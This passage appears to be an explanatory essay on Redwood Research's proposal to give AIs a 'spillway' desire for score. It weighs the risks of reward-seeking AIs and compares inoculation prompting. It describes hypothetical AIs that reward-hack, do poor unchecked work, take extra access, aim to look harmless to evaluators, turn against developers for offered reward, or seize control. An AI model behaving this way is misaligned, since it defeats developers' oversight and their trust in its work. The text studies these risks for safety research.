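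Whether a desire for score is preferable depends on how dangerous it is compared with the alternatives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that AIs which want reward or something close to it can usually be satisfied with few resources, and have less reason to cooperate with one another because each cares mainly about its own current task. They also tend to misbehave early and openly, since they can't wait years for an opportunity. But the essay also argues that they would probably do poor work wherever nobody can check it, including on AI safety, and that someone else could offer them reward for turning against their developers. Their motives could also change during use if one copy acquired an ambitious goal and passed it on through shared memory. A sufficiently powerful one might seize control to secure its reward, even if it wanted little.

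Redwood Research describes many problems with the spillway proposal. A desire for score is enough to earn full reward alone, so it might displace the good motives that are supposed to take over later. Further training in good behaviour might not restore them, because an AI that wants a high score would behave well to get one. Redwood Research hopes that deeply taught values would survive, or that training could link them to the spillway motive so that strengthening one strengthened the other. Experiments by Baines and colleagues are discouraging, because a small share of contrary examples largely overrode what their model had learned from documents.

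The method also assumes that the AI exploits rewards for a purpose. An agent that takes permanent rights out of habit won't stop when its score is guaranteed. Redwood Research answers that such habits are easier to notice and train away. An AI that learned its skills in pursuit of a score may also stop trying hard once the score is certain. Developers could offer extra marks for effort, but that would give the AI a reason to exploit the marking again.

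Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose to a spillway motive, and developers could use both. Redwood Research thinks preparing the motive beforehand has an advantage, because an AI may learn to ignore a prompt that always permits the same thing. But Jose and Stastny found it easier to teach their model a new association than to replace an old one, and a spillway has to replace one if the model already connects reward hacking with power-seeking. A new, specific motive might still be easier to instil than a better opinion of hacking.

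Guaranteeing full marks can bring back Byrnes's problem. Developers may want to guarantee them only if the AI does nothing dangerous, and Redwood Research warns that the AI might then concentrate on looking harmless. An unconditional guarantee avoids this, but developers can't then deter dangerous actions by threatening a lower score.

Redwood Research published the proposal while its experiments were still running, so it had no results to report. One informative trial would be to train the migration agent with a faulty check, then give it new jobs and tell it on half of them that its score is already settled. If it took extra access only on the other half, a desire for score would be the likely cause. If it took the same amount on both halves, either it had another motive or it didn't believe what it was told.
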